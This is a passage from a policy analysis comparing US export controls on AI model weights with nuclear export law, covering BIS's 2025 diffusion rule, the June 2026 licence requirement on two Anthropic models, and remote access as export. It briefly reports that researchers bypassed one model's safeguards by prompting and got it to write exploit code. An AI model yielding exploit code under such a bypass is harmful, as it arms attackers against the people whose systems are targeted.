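The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of them. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and its developer could have exported the weights without a licence under 4E091, even though the file would be the same size. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but nobody can reliably tell from a weights file how much computation went into training it, so BIS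 would have had to rely on the developer's records.

### Training on another model's answers

A developer might try to stay under the threshold by splitting the work between two models and training the second on the first one's answers. Under BIS's rule for such cases, if more than 10 per cent of a new model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations that the other model had used to generate the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations from its training too.

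Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 operations. A fifth of the tokens, 2 trillion, are unpublished answers from a closed model that also has a trillion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Generating text only requires running the model forward, at 2N operations per token, so those answers took another 4 × 10^24. The total is:

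(6 × 10^25) + (0.4 × 10^25) + (5 × 10^25) = 1.14 × 10^26

Neither model reaches the threshold alone, but the new model's weights would need a licence. If the older model's weights were public, the total would be only 6.4 × 10^25, and the new weights could be exported without a licence.

A developer could not have avoided the rule by mixing answers from several closed models, because it had to add the training operations of the most compute-intensive one to its own total. Publishing the answers would have avoided this, since BIS counted only unpublished data. Entry 4E091 did not cover the answers, so a developer could send them abroad without a licence under that entry.

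### Open, ageing and modified models

4E091 did not cover published weights, however much computation had gone into them. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged that, for now, the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks. The beneficiaries it mentioned included safety researchers, small translation companies, and governments that want to assess a model's dangers for themselves. It thought the people who could take advantage of closed weights were their developer, those who negotiated access, and thieves.

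BIS also exempted closed models that had fallen behind open ones, because nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. A closed model needed no licence if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on a range of widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the effective threshold would triple from 10^26. The threshold was not supposed to fall again when training methods improved. The best open model did not have to be American, so a Chinese developer could have raised the US threshold by publishing a better one.

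This gave BIS a practical way to release ageing models from control, which a rule copied from plutonium accounting would lack. But it compared models by computation, although the preamble (the explanation before the regulation) describes the exclusion as being for less powerful models. A developer with secret and unusually efficient methods could have freely exported a model better than any open one, while an inefficient developer might have needed a licence for a model worse than one anybody could download. An exporter claiming the exclusion had to rely on guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS to classify the model.

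Developers can also take open weights, train them further and keep the result closed. BIS allowed them to export such models if the additional training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or within 25 per cent of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but the company could still export the new weights because its own training is within the limit.

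BIS gave the first of these limits as 2 × 10^25 in the preamble. A company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations could have been over the limit in the preamble but under the one in the regulation, whose text would normally prevail. The difference stops mattering once matching the best open model takes more than 10^26 operations, because 25 per cent of that is higher than either figure.

### Who needed a licence

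BIS listed 19 destinations where it thought the risk of diversion was low: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, ten of the European Union's 27 members, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The licence requirement applied worldwide, but a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) lifted it for many companies headquartered in those destinations. These companies could receive weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, as long as they kept the weights in a facility that met BIS's security conditions. No other licence exception covered weights.

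For companies that are headquartered outside the 19 destinations, or whose parent company is, BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, so the applicant would have to persuade BIS to make an exception.

A company's headquarters therefore mattered more than the location of its servers. A French cloud company could have used AIA to put a US developer's weights in its data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company would have needed a licence to put them in its data centre in Paris, and would probably not have got one. For nuclear general licences, by contrast, the NRC and the Energy Department mainly list the countries that an item or technology may go to.

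BIS described its licensing policy in three different ways. In one part of the preamble, it said it planned to apply the presumption of denial to every application for these weights. Later, it said it would presume approval for the 19 destinations and denial for all others. The regulation itself contains only one presumption, which is of denial for companies from outside the 19.

The difference would have mattered to a French company that wanted to run the weights at its Shanghai office. It would have needed a licence because AIA did not extend to China. Both versions in the preamble suggest that BIS would have refused one, but the regulation contains no presumption against a French company, wherever its office is. BIS could still have refused after reviewing the company's application.

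Classifying weights as technology also brought them under the deemed export rule, but BIS removed most of that rule's effect by exempting "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the 19 destinations. The exemption did not depend on the employee's nationality, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US developer could have worked with the weights without a licence. The preamble refers more loosely to persons employed by such companies, but the regulation's wording would probably have excluded contractors and visiting researchers. The exemption covered only deemed exports, so even a permanent employee would have needed some other permission to take a copy abroad.

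BIS also set out what it expected of cloud companies that train models for customers. If the customer was headquartered outside the 19 destinations and the model would reach the threshold, BIS considered this a "red flag" that the customer might send the finished weights abroad. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to do so. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that one was necessary.

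### A technology label with other duties

The table matches the main provisions with the nuclear category that each most resembles. Some fit more than one category.

| Provision for weights | Closest nuclear category | Nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed exports, with an exemption for permanent staff | Technology | Part 810 covers foreign employees, with easier terms for vetted staff at nuclear plants |
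| Exclusion of published weights | Technology | Part 810 excludes public information |
| Exclusion of closed models that lag behind open ones | Technology | The Energy Department considers whether comparable technology is available elsewhere |
| Warning to cloud companies that train models for foreign customers | Technology | Part 810 controls assistance |
| Technical threshold of 10^26 operations | Equipment | The NRC defines a pressure vessel partly by its performance |
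| AIA for companies from listed destinations | Equipment or technology | The NRC and the Energy Department both give standing permission for listed destinations |
| Licence for reexports and in-country transfers | Equipment or material | Retransfer of either generally needs US consent |
| Secure storage abroad | Material | Holders must guard nuclear material |
| Counting the operations of a model that generated training data | Material | US consent rights extend to plutonium made from exported goods |
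| Control of weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips | Material | The same consent rights |

Only the first two rows depend on the technology label. BIS could have listed weights as a commodity and kept all the other provisions. The deemed-export rule would not have applied to weights, but BIS had already exempted the foreigners most likely to see them. Publication would no longer have ended the control automatically, but BIS could have excluded open weights in the entry itself. The practical difference would have been fairly small and would have affected mainly foreign contractors and visitors.

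The label would have mattered more if BIS had later decided to control open weights, because BIS would have needed an exception like the ones for encryption software and gun files.

BIS adopted only part of the material approach. It required secure storage for weights abroad but did not require a count of copies. It did require approved data-centre operators to account for their chips at each facility every six months. This division was sensible because an inventory does not reveal whether weights have been copied.

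### From non-enforcement to repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump returned to office, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department issued a press release that called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later noticed that the department "announced" a rescission in the web version of the press release but only "initiated" one in the PDF. The PDF was more accurate, because Commerce still had to issue a new regulation to remove the rule.

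That took much longer than the press release implied. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking, BIS planned in spring 2025 to rescind "portions" of the rule and replace it with a simpler framework. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it on 13 March. Tom's Hardware reported that the draft would have required investment from foreign companies. It also cited a US official who told Reuters that the draft had never got beyond an early stage.

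Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether Commerce should have submitted the May 2025 announcement to Congress. An agency must send each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. Commerce argued that the announcement was only the first step in a longer process. In May 2026, GAO agreed about the planned rescission, since Commerce had not yet taken any of the steps needed to complete it. But GAO decided that the non-enforcement policy was already final and was a rule that Commerce had to submit. The diffusion rule therefore remained legally in effect.

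The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had not submitted the policy and had not indicated whether it would. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, expected the decision to have little practical effect, because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a licence requirement. It also thought the decision had added to the confusion. A developer that sent a frontier model's weights to a Brazilian company without a licence at that time would have broken a rule that BIS had said it would not enforce. When Commerce wanted a licence requirement for two Anthropic models in June 2026, it wrote to the company instead of relying on entry 4E091, which was still in the regulations.

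BIS probably repealed the diffusion rule in November 2026 as part of the interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. The interim final rule restored older licence requirements for advanced chips and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Gayed, who reported the repeal, also described an exemption for US-headquartered companies in five countries, and Morrison Foerster describes the same exemption in the interim final rule. If the repeal was part of that rule, the diffusion rule was in the regulations for about 22 months.

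The new rule replaced the controls on chips, but the control on weights seems to have no replacement. BIS's announcement discussed chips, servers and remote access, but not weights. Gayed's investment newsletter is a weak source for a point of law, and BIS had once planned to rescind only portions of the diffusion rule, so some of its text on weights may have survived.

### Models above the threshold

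When the diffusion rule took effect, 4E091 may not have covered any released model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released a month later, as the first model in its data estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its projection for 2027 was about 10 in a more cautious scenario and about 80 in the most aggressive one.

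These are projections, and a count would be difficult because some developers do not report how much computation they use. Epoch AI also included only notable models and counted each new training run once, however many versions the developer made from it. Under 4E091, exporting each closed version would have required separate permission, so the number of controlled weights files could have been much higher.

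Epoch AI's central projection assumed that the computation used in the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the level of the largest run would be a tenth of the largest run's level about 18 months later. The exclusion for models that lagged behind open ones would have partly offset this. By December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one, so 4E091 might have applied mainly to the newest closed models, even if dozens of others had passed 10^26.

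## Whether using a model remotely is an export

BIS's diffusion rule left people abroad free to use American models through apps and APIs. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Ordinary users had never held the weights, so to stop them the department had to treat sending questions to a model and reading its answers as a kind of export.

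### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

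On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required a licence to send either model abroad or release it to a foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had often used such letters to control chip exports to specific customers in China, but never on this scale. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

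Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not mention cybersecurity, but other accounts of the government's case did. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown that a bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities.

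Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the demonstration the company had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic's tests are a good answer to Amazon's particular examples. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, although Anthropic says it exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

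On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time and left Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

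Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had promised in return to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He did not define either condition or provide for an appeal.

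### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows controls on items that foreign military intelligence might obtain. The section applies only to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his licence requirement covered every foreign person. A hospital in Norway would have needed a licence to use Fable 5 because of a risk from Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding a risk, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement under this section.

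Diverted goods usually pass through third countries, which Commerce could cite to defend the worldwide reach. An account registered in Oslo may belong to someone in Moscow, and a developer that sees only prompts and payment details may not notice. That risk is a reason to make developers check who their customers are, but it does not explain why a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's staff needed a licence when an unvetted American customer did not.

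The other ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. This provision suits a worldwide control better because it does not depend on military intelligence in particular countries. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The main objection is procedural.

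On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also wanted to know:

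- what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk;
- whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard;
- whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily first;
- what would persuade the department to lift the requirement.

Before officials use the emerging-technology power to control a technology, they must consider its development abroad, so it matters whether other models could find the same flaws. If Kimi K2.7 could, a Chinese developer already had the ability that Amazon had demonstrated.

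Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the action had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. He also denied that a phone call had prompted the decision, and said that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses model risks.

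Kessler's answer works better for section 744.22(b) than for the emerging-technology power. BIS may well be able to send an is-informed letter on its own. But the members of Congress were asking about the steps for identifying an emerging technology, and it isn't obvious that BIS could skip those steps by sending a letter instead of publishing a regulation. If Anthropic had applied for a licence to serve one customer in Norway, four departments could have reviewed the application, yet Commerce alone had decided that every foreign customer needed a licence. The Secretary of Energy, by contrast, cannot authorize nuclear technology exports alone.

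### From a prompt to an export

A valid licence requirement still applies only to exports, reexports and transfers. To stop Anthropic from answering foreign users, Commerce needed an argument with roughly these steps:

1. The model is an item subject to the EAR.
2. Letting someone use the model sends it to them or reveals it to them.
3. Anthropic therefore exports the model when it answers a foreign user, and needs a licence to do so.

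The first step is new but plausible. However, the argument looks stronger than it is because "model" can mean two things. A model in the sense of weights and code is probably an item of some kind, but users don't receive it. If the word instead means the model's abilities, users do get the benefit of them, but an ability is not a commodity, software or technology. Commerce needs a single meaning that works in both of the first two steps.

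BIS had addressed a similar question for cloud services in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau consistently took the view that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June, and companies widely relied on them. Suppose a German firm uses American engineering software over the internet to test a bridge design. The firm receives the results, but the program stays on the American company's servers. A person who asks Fable 5 to translate a contract is in much the same position.

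Advisory opinions are weaker than regulations, and BIS could change its interpretation. The opinions also don't rule out controls on what a service sends back, if a model's answers can themselves be technology. But a developer that exports an answer hasn't exported the model, and Harvard Law Review's essay points out that Lutnick's letter named the two models, not particular answers.

The rules on release create another difficulty for Commerce. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the architecture. After a thousand conversations, she may have a good sense of what the model can do without knowing how to build it.

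The deemed export rule does not cover object code, so a company can give a foreign colleague in California a complete executable program without exporting anything, even though she might be able to reconstruct some of the source code from it. It would be odd if letting her send questions to a program on someone else's server counted as an export when giving her a copy did not. This argument only covers users in the United States. Sending object code to Berlin is an export, so a user there has to rely on the argument that Anthropic never sent her the program.

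Commerce's best reply is that remote access allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a very large number of another model's answers. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted its models' abilities this way. Commerce could argue that if enough answers can transfer much of what a model can do, giving access to the model is a slow way of exporting it.

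This describes a real loss to the developer, but it fits the law badly. The rival ends up with different weights and does not learn the original ones. Distillation also depends on how many answers somebody collects. If a rival needs a billion words of answers, a customer who receives 20,000 words a day would take about 137 years to collect them, while 10,000 such accounts working together would take five days. A control aimed at distillation would therefore apply to the 10,000 accounts but not to the single customer. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues similarly that if the possibility of reverse-engineering object code does not make sharing the code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make using a model a release.

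The argument that a release has occurred is much stronger for Anthropic's engineers, who can open the weights themselves, than for its customers. But Lutnick at first applied the same requirement to both groups.

### Electricity or assistance

Remote access to a model is similar to buying electricity from a nuclear plant in another country. When a US plant sells power to a Canadian utility, the Energy Department has to authorize the export of electricity under a law about the power supply, but nobody regards the sale as an export of the reactor or its design. The utility gets the benefit of the reactor without being able to inspect it, move it or build another, and the benefit ends if the plant stops supplying power. The shutdown in June showed how quickly a developer can end remote access to a model.

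The comparison to electricity fails when the content of an answer matters. Electricity is uniform and teaches the customer nothing, while a model's answers can range from a harmless menu translation to step-by-step instructions for breaking into a hospital's network. Such instructions are closer to the help of a visiting engineer, which Part 810 controls as assistance whether or not the engineer reveals the design of an American plant.

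So a model's answer is like electricity in most conversations and like assistance in a few. The EAR don't control assistance as broadly as Part 810 does, so Commerce had to describe help from a model as an export of the model. A rule closer to Part 810 could have listed the dangerous activities, such as writing code to exploit unpatched software, and required a licence for helping foreigners with them. That rule would not have affected most of Fable 5's users.

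Such a rule would be harder to follow for AI than for reactors, because a consulting engineer knows whose plant he is working on, while an AI developer knows little more than what the user types. A security team looking for flaws in its own software may type exactly what an attacker would. Anthropic's filters deal with this by blocking many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 to named organizations, which is closer to the Energy Department's specific authorizations, since those depend on knowing who receives the help and for what purpose.

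Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays in the United States. He doubts that a system built to control things can govern capabilities effectively. Nuclear law is a partial counterexample because Part 810 has controlled expert help as well as documents, though only in a narrow field with few customers.

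### The lawsuit and the bill

In its lawsuit of 23 June, Legion LegalTech, which builds litigation tools, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the June order and indicated that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Legion claims that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion also has employees in Canada, who would have needed a licence even if Anthropic had managed to keep serving Americans.

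The act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies, so it is important for Legion to show that Commerce went beyond the act. But Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so a judge may find that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that he reserved the right to bring the order back. As of early December there was no reported ruling, and whether access is an export remained unsettled.

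Congress could settle much of this question by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House approved it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page for the bill, *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, and both versions went to the Senate Banking Committee. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

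The U.S. House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS control a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The user and the item could be in the same country, so a Chinese citizen in San Francisco who uses a model on a server in Oregon would fit the definition of remote access. BIS would no longer need to prove a release, but it would still have to show that the model was an item subject to export law.

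Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks Commerce lacks this power today. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency may already have. Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is more cautious, saying only that current law does not "explicitly" address remote access. BIS also went ahead with its own rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, so it evidently believes it can regulate some remote use. That rule concerns chips in data centres and does not show that a chatbot's answer is an export.

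The House bill would also require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, including the risk they address and their economic effects. Because this duty applies to regulations, a private letter to one company, like Lutnick's in June, might not trigger it.

### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The order explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security noted that Trump had cited no statute allowing a licensing system, and expected the courts to block one without a plausible legal basis.

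OpenAI's experience suggests how the framework works in practice. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had permitted a broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued to obtain information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

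In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He points out that because the framework is unpublished, it is unclear which models it covers or whether developers in it may share models with foreign governments. In the Center for American Progress article, which he also wrote, Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He objects to leaving the decision to a president without published standards or judicial review, because an administration could then favour its friends when choosing trusted partners.

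Unlike a nuclear licence, the framework is not legally required before a developer releases a model. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's pathway. Developers have to guess what might prompt BIS to send a letter, without criteria like the NRC's, which applicants can read and hold the agency to.

Much of that threat depends on the claim that remote use is an export. If a court rejected that claim, BIS could still stop a developer from sending weights abroad, and perhaps from showing them to foreign employees. But BIS could not use the same letter to cut off customers who only send prompts to servers in the United States. A developer might cooperate anyway, since it may want government contracts and would rather not test the claim in court itself.

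## Retransfer, modified copies and weights trained abroad

Anthropic could cut off its foreign users in June 2026 because the weights of Fable 5 were on machines it controlled. Once a copy is abroad, control depends on legal duties that apply to the file wherever it goes. The holder might alter the file before passing it on. A foreign laboratory might also train its own weights on American chips, in which case the equipment was exported but the weights were not.

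### Consent rights and labelled uranium

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a foreign government to accept certain conditions before major nuclear trade can begin. It must agree not to pass on American reactors or nuclear material without US consent, and to get US approval before anyone enriches or reprocesses the material. Safeguards must stay on these exports for as long as the country holds them, even if the agreement ends. If a country that is not a recognized nuclear-weapon state tests a nuclear explosive or abandons IAEA safeguards, the United States can demand the exports back.

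The conditions also cover special nuclear material the buyer produces with the exports. A large power reactor makes more than 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, about 25 of the IAEA's significant quantities, so consent rights over the reactor alone would leave much of the danger uncontrolled. If the United States shares sensitive nuclear technology, such as a process for enriching uranium, the conditions also apply to the plants the recipient builds with it and the material from those plants.

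Fuel plants mix uranium from different suppliers, and nobody can tell which atoms came from where. Governments use "obligations", which are labels in the accounts showing whose conditions apply to a batch. Australian uranium enriched by a US company carries both countries' labels. If a plant mixes 30 tonnes of US-labelled uranium with 70 tonnes without that label, 30 tonnes of the mixture keep the label, and it doesn't matter which 30. If a reactor from another supplier then burns that mixture, 30 per cent of the plutonium it makes gets the US label. If the US supplied the reactor, US consent rights cover all the plutonium.

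### Passing on know-how and weights

There are no such accounts for nuclear know-how. The Department of Energy instead judges a retransfer as if the US exporter were sending the technology directly to the final user. Suppose a Canadian company asks an American company for technology for a Canadian-designed CANDU reactor. The general authorization covers the request if the reactor is in Canada, but the American company needs a specific authorization first if the reactor is in a country not on the approved list. Companies that use the general authorization must also assure the department in writing that their contract restricts onward transfers.

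American goods and technology stay subject to the EAR wherever they are, and whoever holds them must comply. A company in Kuala Lumpur that wants to send American weights to Jakarta may therefore need a licence from BIS, even if it has never signed an agreement. Releasing technology can also be a "deemed reexport", for example when a German company shows it to an Indian engineer in Berlin.

In its 2025 diffusion rule, BIS required a licence to export the weights in entry 4E091, reexport them or transfer them within a country. Its licence exception for weights covered all three.

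### Weights as the product of a plant

BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad. Such rules extend US control to things made abroad with US technology or equipment. Under section 734.9(l), foreign-made weights were subject to the EAR if they fit entry 4E091 and came from a plant outside the United States that either was controlled computing equipment or had such equipment as a "major component".

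Under these rules, a major component is equipment essential to producing the item. BIS explained that chips and servers qualify because they are critical to producing the weights. A data centre is therefore the plant that produces the weights.

Under an older rule, which BIS extended to the whole world in 2025, even a chip made in Taiwan is subject to the EAR if its makers used certain US software, technology or manufacturing equipment. The US claim on a Brazilian laboratory's weights could therefore rest on their having been trained on a Taiwanese chip designed with American software.

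This rule is close to the nuclear rule on produced material. Like plutonium from an exported reactor, the weights may never have been in the United States, and the US claim over them depends on the equipment that made them. The two rules also have a similar purpose. BIS argued that weights are just as dangerous wherever somebody trains them. Without the rule, an American company could have avoided much of the control by training its next model in Norway.

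The biggest difference is that a nuclear partner consents to US rights over its plutonium and gets something in return, such as a supply of fuel. Washington has also given Japan and the European nuclear community, Euratom, long-term advance approval to reprocess used fuel. The partner's own officials then keep the accounts and enforce the conditions. Brazil never agreed to section 734.9(l), so no Brazilian official would have had to help enforce it. A unilateral rule is also easier to drop. Safeguards under a Section 123 agreement continue after the agreement ends, whereas no foreign government had any remaining obligation to the United States under the diffusion rule when BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025.

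Chips also contribute less to a model's weights than a reactor does to plutonium. A reactor running on uranium makes plutonium whether or not its operator intends to. Chips do general arithmetic, and what a model can do depends heavily on the laboratory's data and methods. The US claim on the weights is therefore weaker than its claim on the plutonium, although the chips may be the hardest part for the laboratory to replace.

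BIS set no minimum share of training that controlled chips had to perform. A laboratory might do 99 per cent of a model's training on uncontrolled chips and the last 1 per cent on controlled ones. Read literally, section 734.9(l) could then cover the whole model, because controlled chips produced the final weights. With uranium, a 1 per cent share would put a US label on only 1 per cent of the mixture.

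### One model, from training to retransfer

Suppose a Brazilian laboratory in São Paulo trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations on US-controlled chips. It quantizes the model, storing each weight less precisely to make the file smaller. It then fine-tunes the smaller version on uncontrolled chips, using another 10^25 operations, and sends the result to a Kenyan company in Nairobi. The table shows how the 2025 rule would have applied, assuming the model was not far enough behind the best open model to be exempt.

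| Step | Subject to the EAR? | Why | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in São Paulo | Yes | Controlled chips produced closed weights above the threshold | No, while the laboratory keeps the weights to itself |
| Quantizing | Yes | A note to the section covers quantized versions | No |
| Fine-tuning on uncontrolled chips | Yes | The chips used for further training make no difference | No |
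| Sending the weights to Nairobi | Yes | The rule covered every destination | Yes, and BIS would probably have refused it |
| Passing a copy to another Kenyan firm | Yes | This is an in-country transfer | Yes |

Not everything subject to the EAR needs a licence, as BIS pointed out when it explained the rule. The laboratory could have trained the model and used it in São Paulo without one, but it might have needed a licence to let an Argentine engineer on its staff inspect the weights, because BIS's exemption for employees covered only companies headquartered in its 19 listed destinations.

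Quantizing changes the file's digital fingerprint but not its legal status, because section 734.9(l) applies to the model rather than the exact file. Fine-tuning on other chips doesn't remove the control either. If it did, a laboratory could escape control with a few hours of extra training on an uncontrolled machine. Such machines are also less common than one might expect, because the chip rule covers many foreign chips made with US tools.

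The laboratory would have needed a licence even to send the weights to its own Kenyan subsidiary, because the parent company was outside the listed destinations. The laboratory could have ended the control at any step by publishing the weights.

### When a model becomes something else

The Brazilian weights would have remained controlled however much further training they received. If another company had added 3 × 10^27 operations, ten times the original training, the result would still have been a modified version of a controlled item, even though that company had contributed far more to it than the laboratory.

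BIS did use a proportion elsewhere. It let some operators of approved data centres fine-tune a controlled model outside the listed destinations if this took no more than 25 per cent of the original's training operations, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation. For the Brazilian model, the limit would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations. Above the limit, BIS wanted to authorize the work separately, much as it did the training of a new frontier model. A retransfer rule could use a similar threshold to decide when a modified model stops being the exported one. But a dangerous skill from the original might survive much unrelated training, and the threshold would favour companies with the most chips.

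Merging is harder to classify. A developer can combine two models by averaging their weights, for example by taking 30 per cent of each number from model A and 70 per cent from model B. If only A were American, the uranium method would put a US label on 30 per cent of the result. That works for uranium because the plant can ship the other 70 per cent without US consent. A developer can't separate the non-US share of a merged model, because A has contributed to every weight. A may also account for more or less than 30 per cent of the merged model's abilities.

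The EAR have a rough equivalent of proportional accounting. A foreign product generally falls outside them if controlled US content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations. Applying this rule to the merged model would require valuing A's contribution, which could be much more than 30 per cent if A supplied the one skill that customers wanted. Merging usually works only for models that descend from the same base. If that base is controlled, both parents are already controlled and the shares don't matter.

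Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs without transferring any weights. Under the 2025 rule, a closed teacher's operations could count toward its student's threshold. But section 734.9(l) also required training on controlled chips, so it would not have covered a student that a foreign laboratory trained on other hardware. Section 123 fills a similar gap for nuclear know-how by extending US conditions to plants built with sensitive American technology. BIS had no such provision for models built with American models' outputs or American training methods.

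### Proving descent

If a Nairobi company denies that its model came from São Paulo, somebody has to prove that it did. Researchers have looked for patterns in the weights that survive retraining.

One method of identifying a modified copy uses the order of a model's internal units. This order is arbitrary, because shuffling the units along with their connections changes the file but not the model's answers. Two models that start from different random numbers would have matching units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measures how well two models match and calculates how often unrelated models would match that well by chance. The method could still identify a copy whose further training was equal to 37.5 per cent of its parent's, above BIS's 25 per cent line.

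Someone trying to hide a copy can defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu's team designed another test that first matches up the units. It identified every related pair they tried, even when they had retrained whole layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact probability of error.

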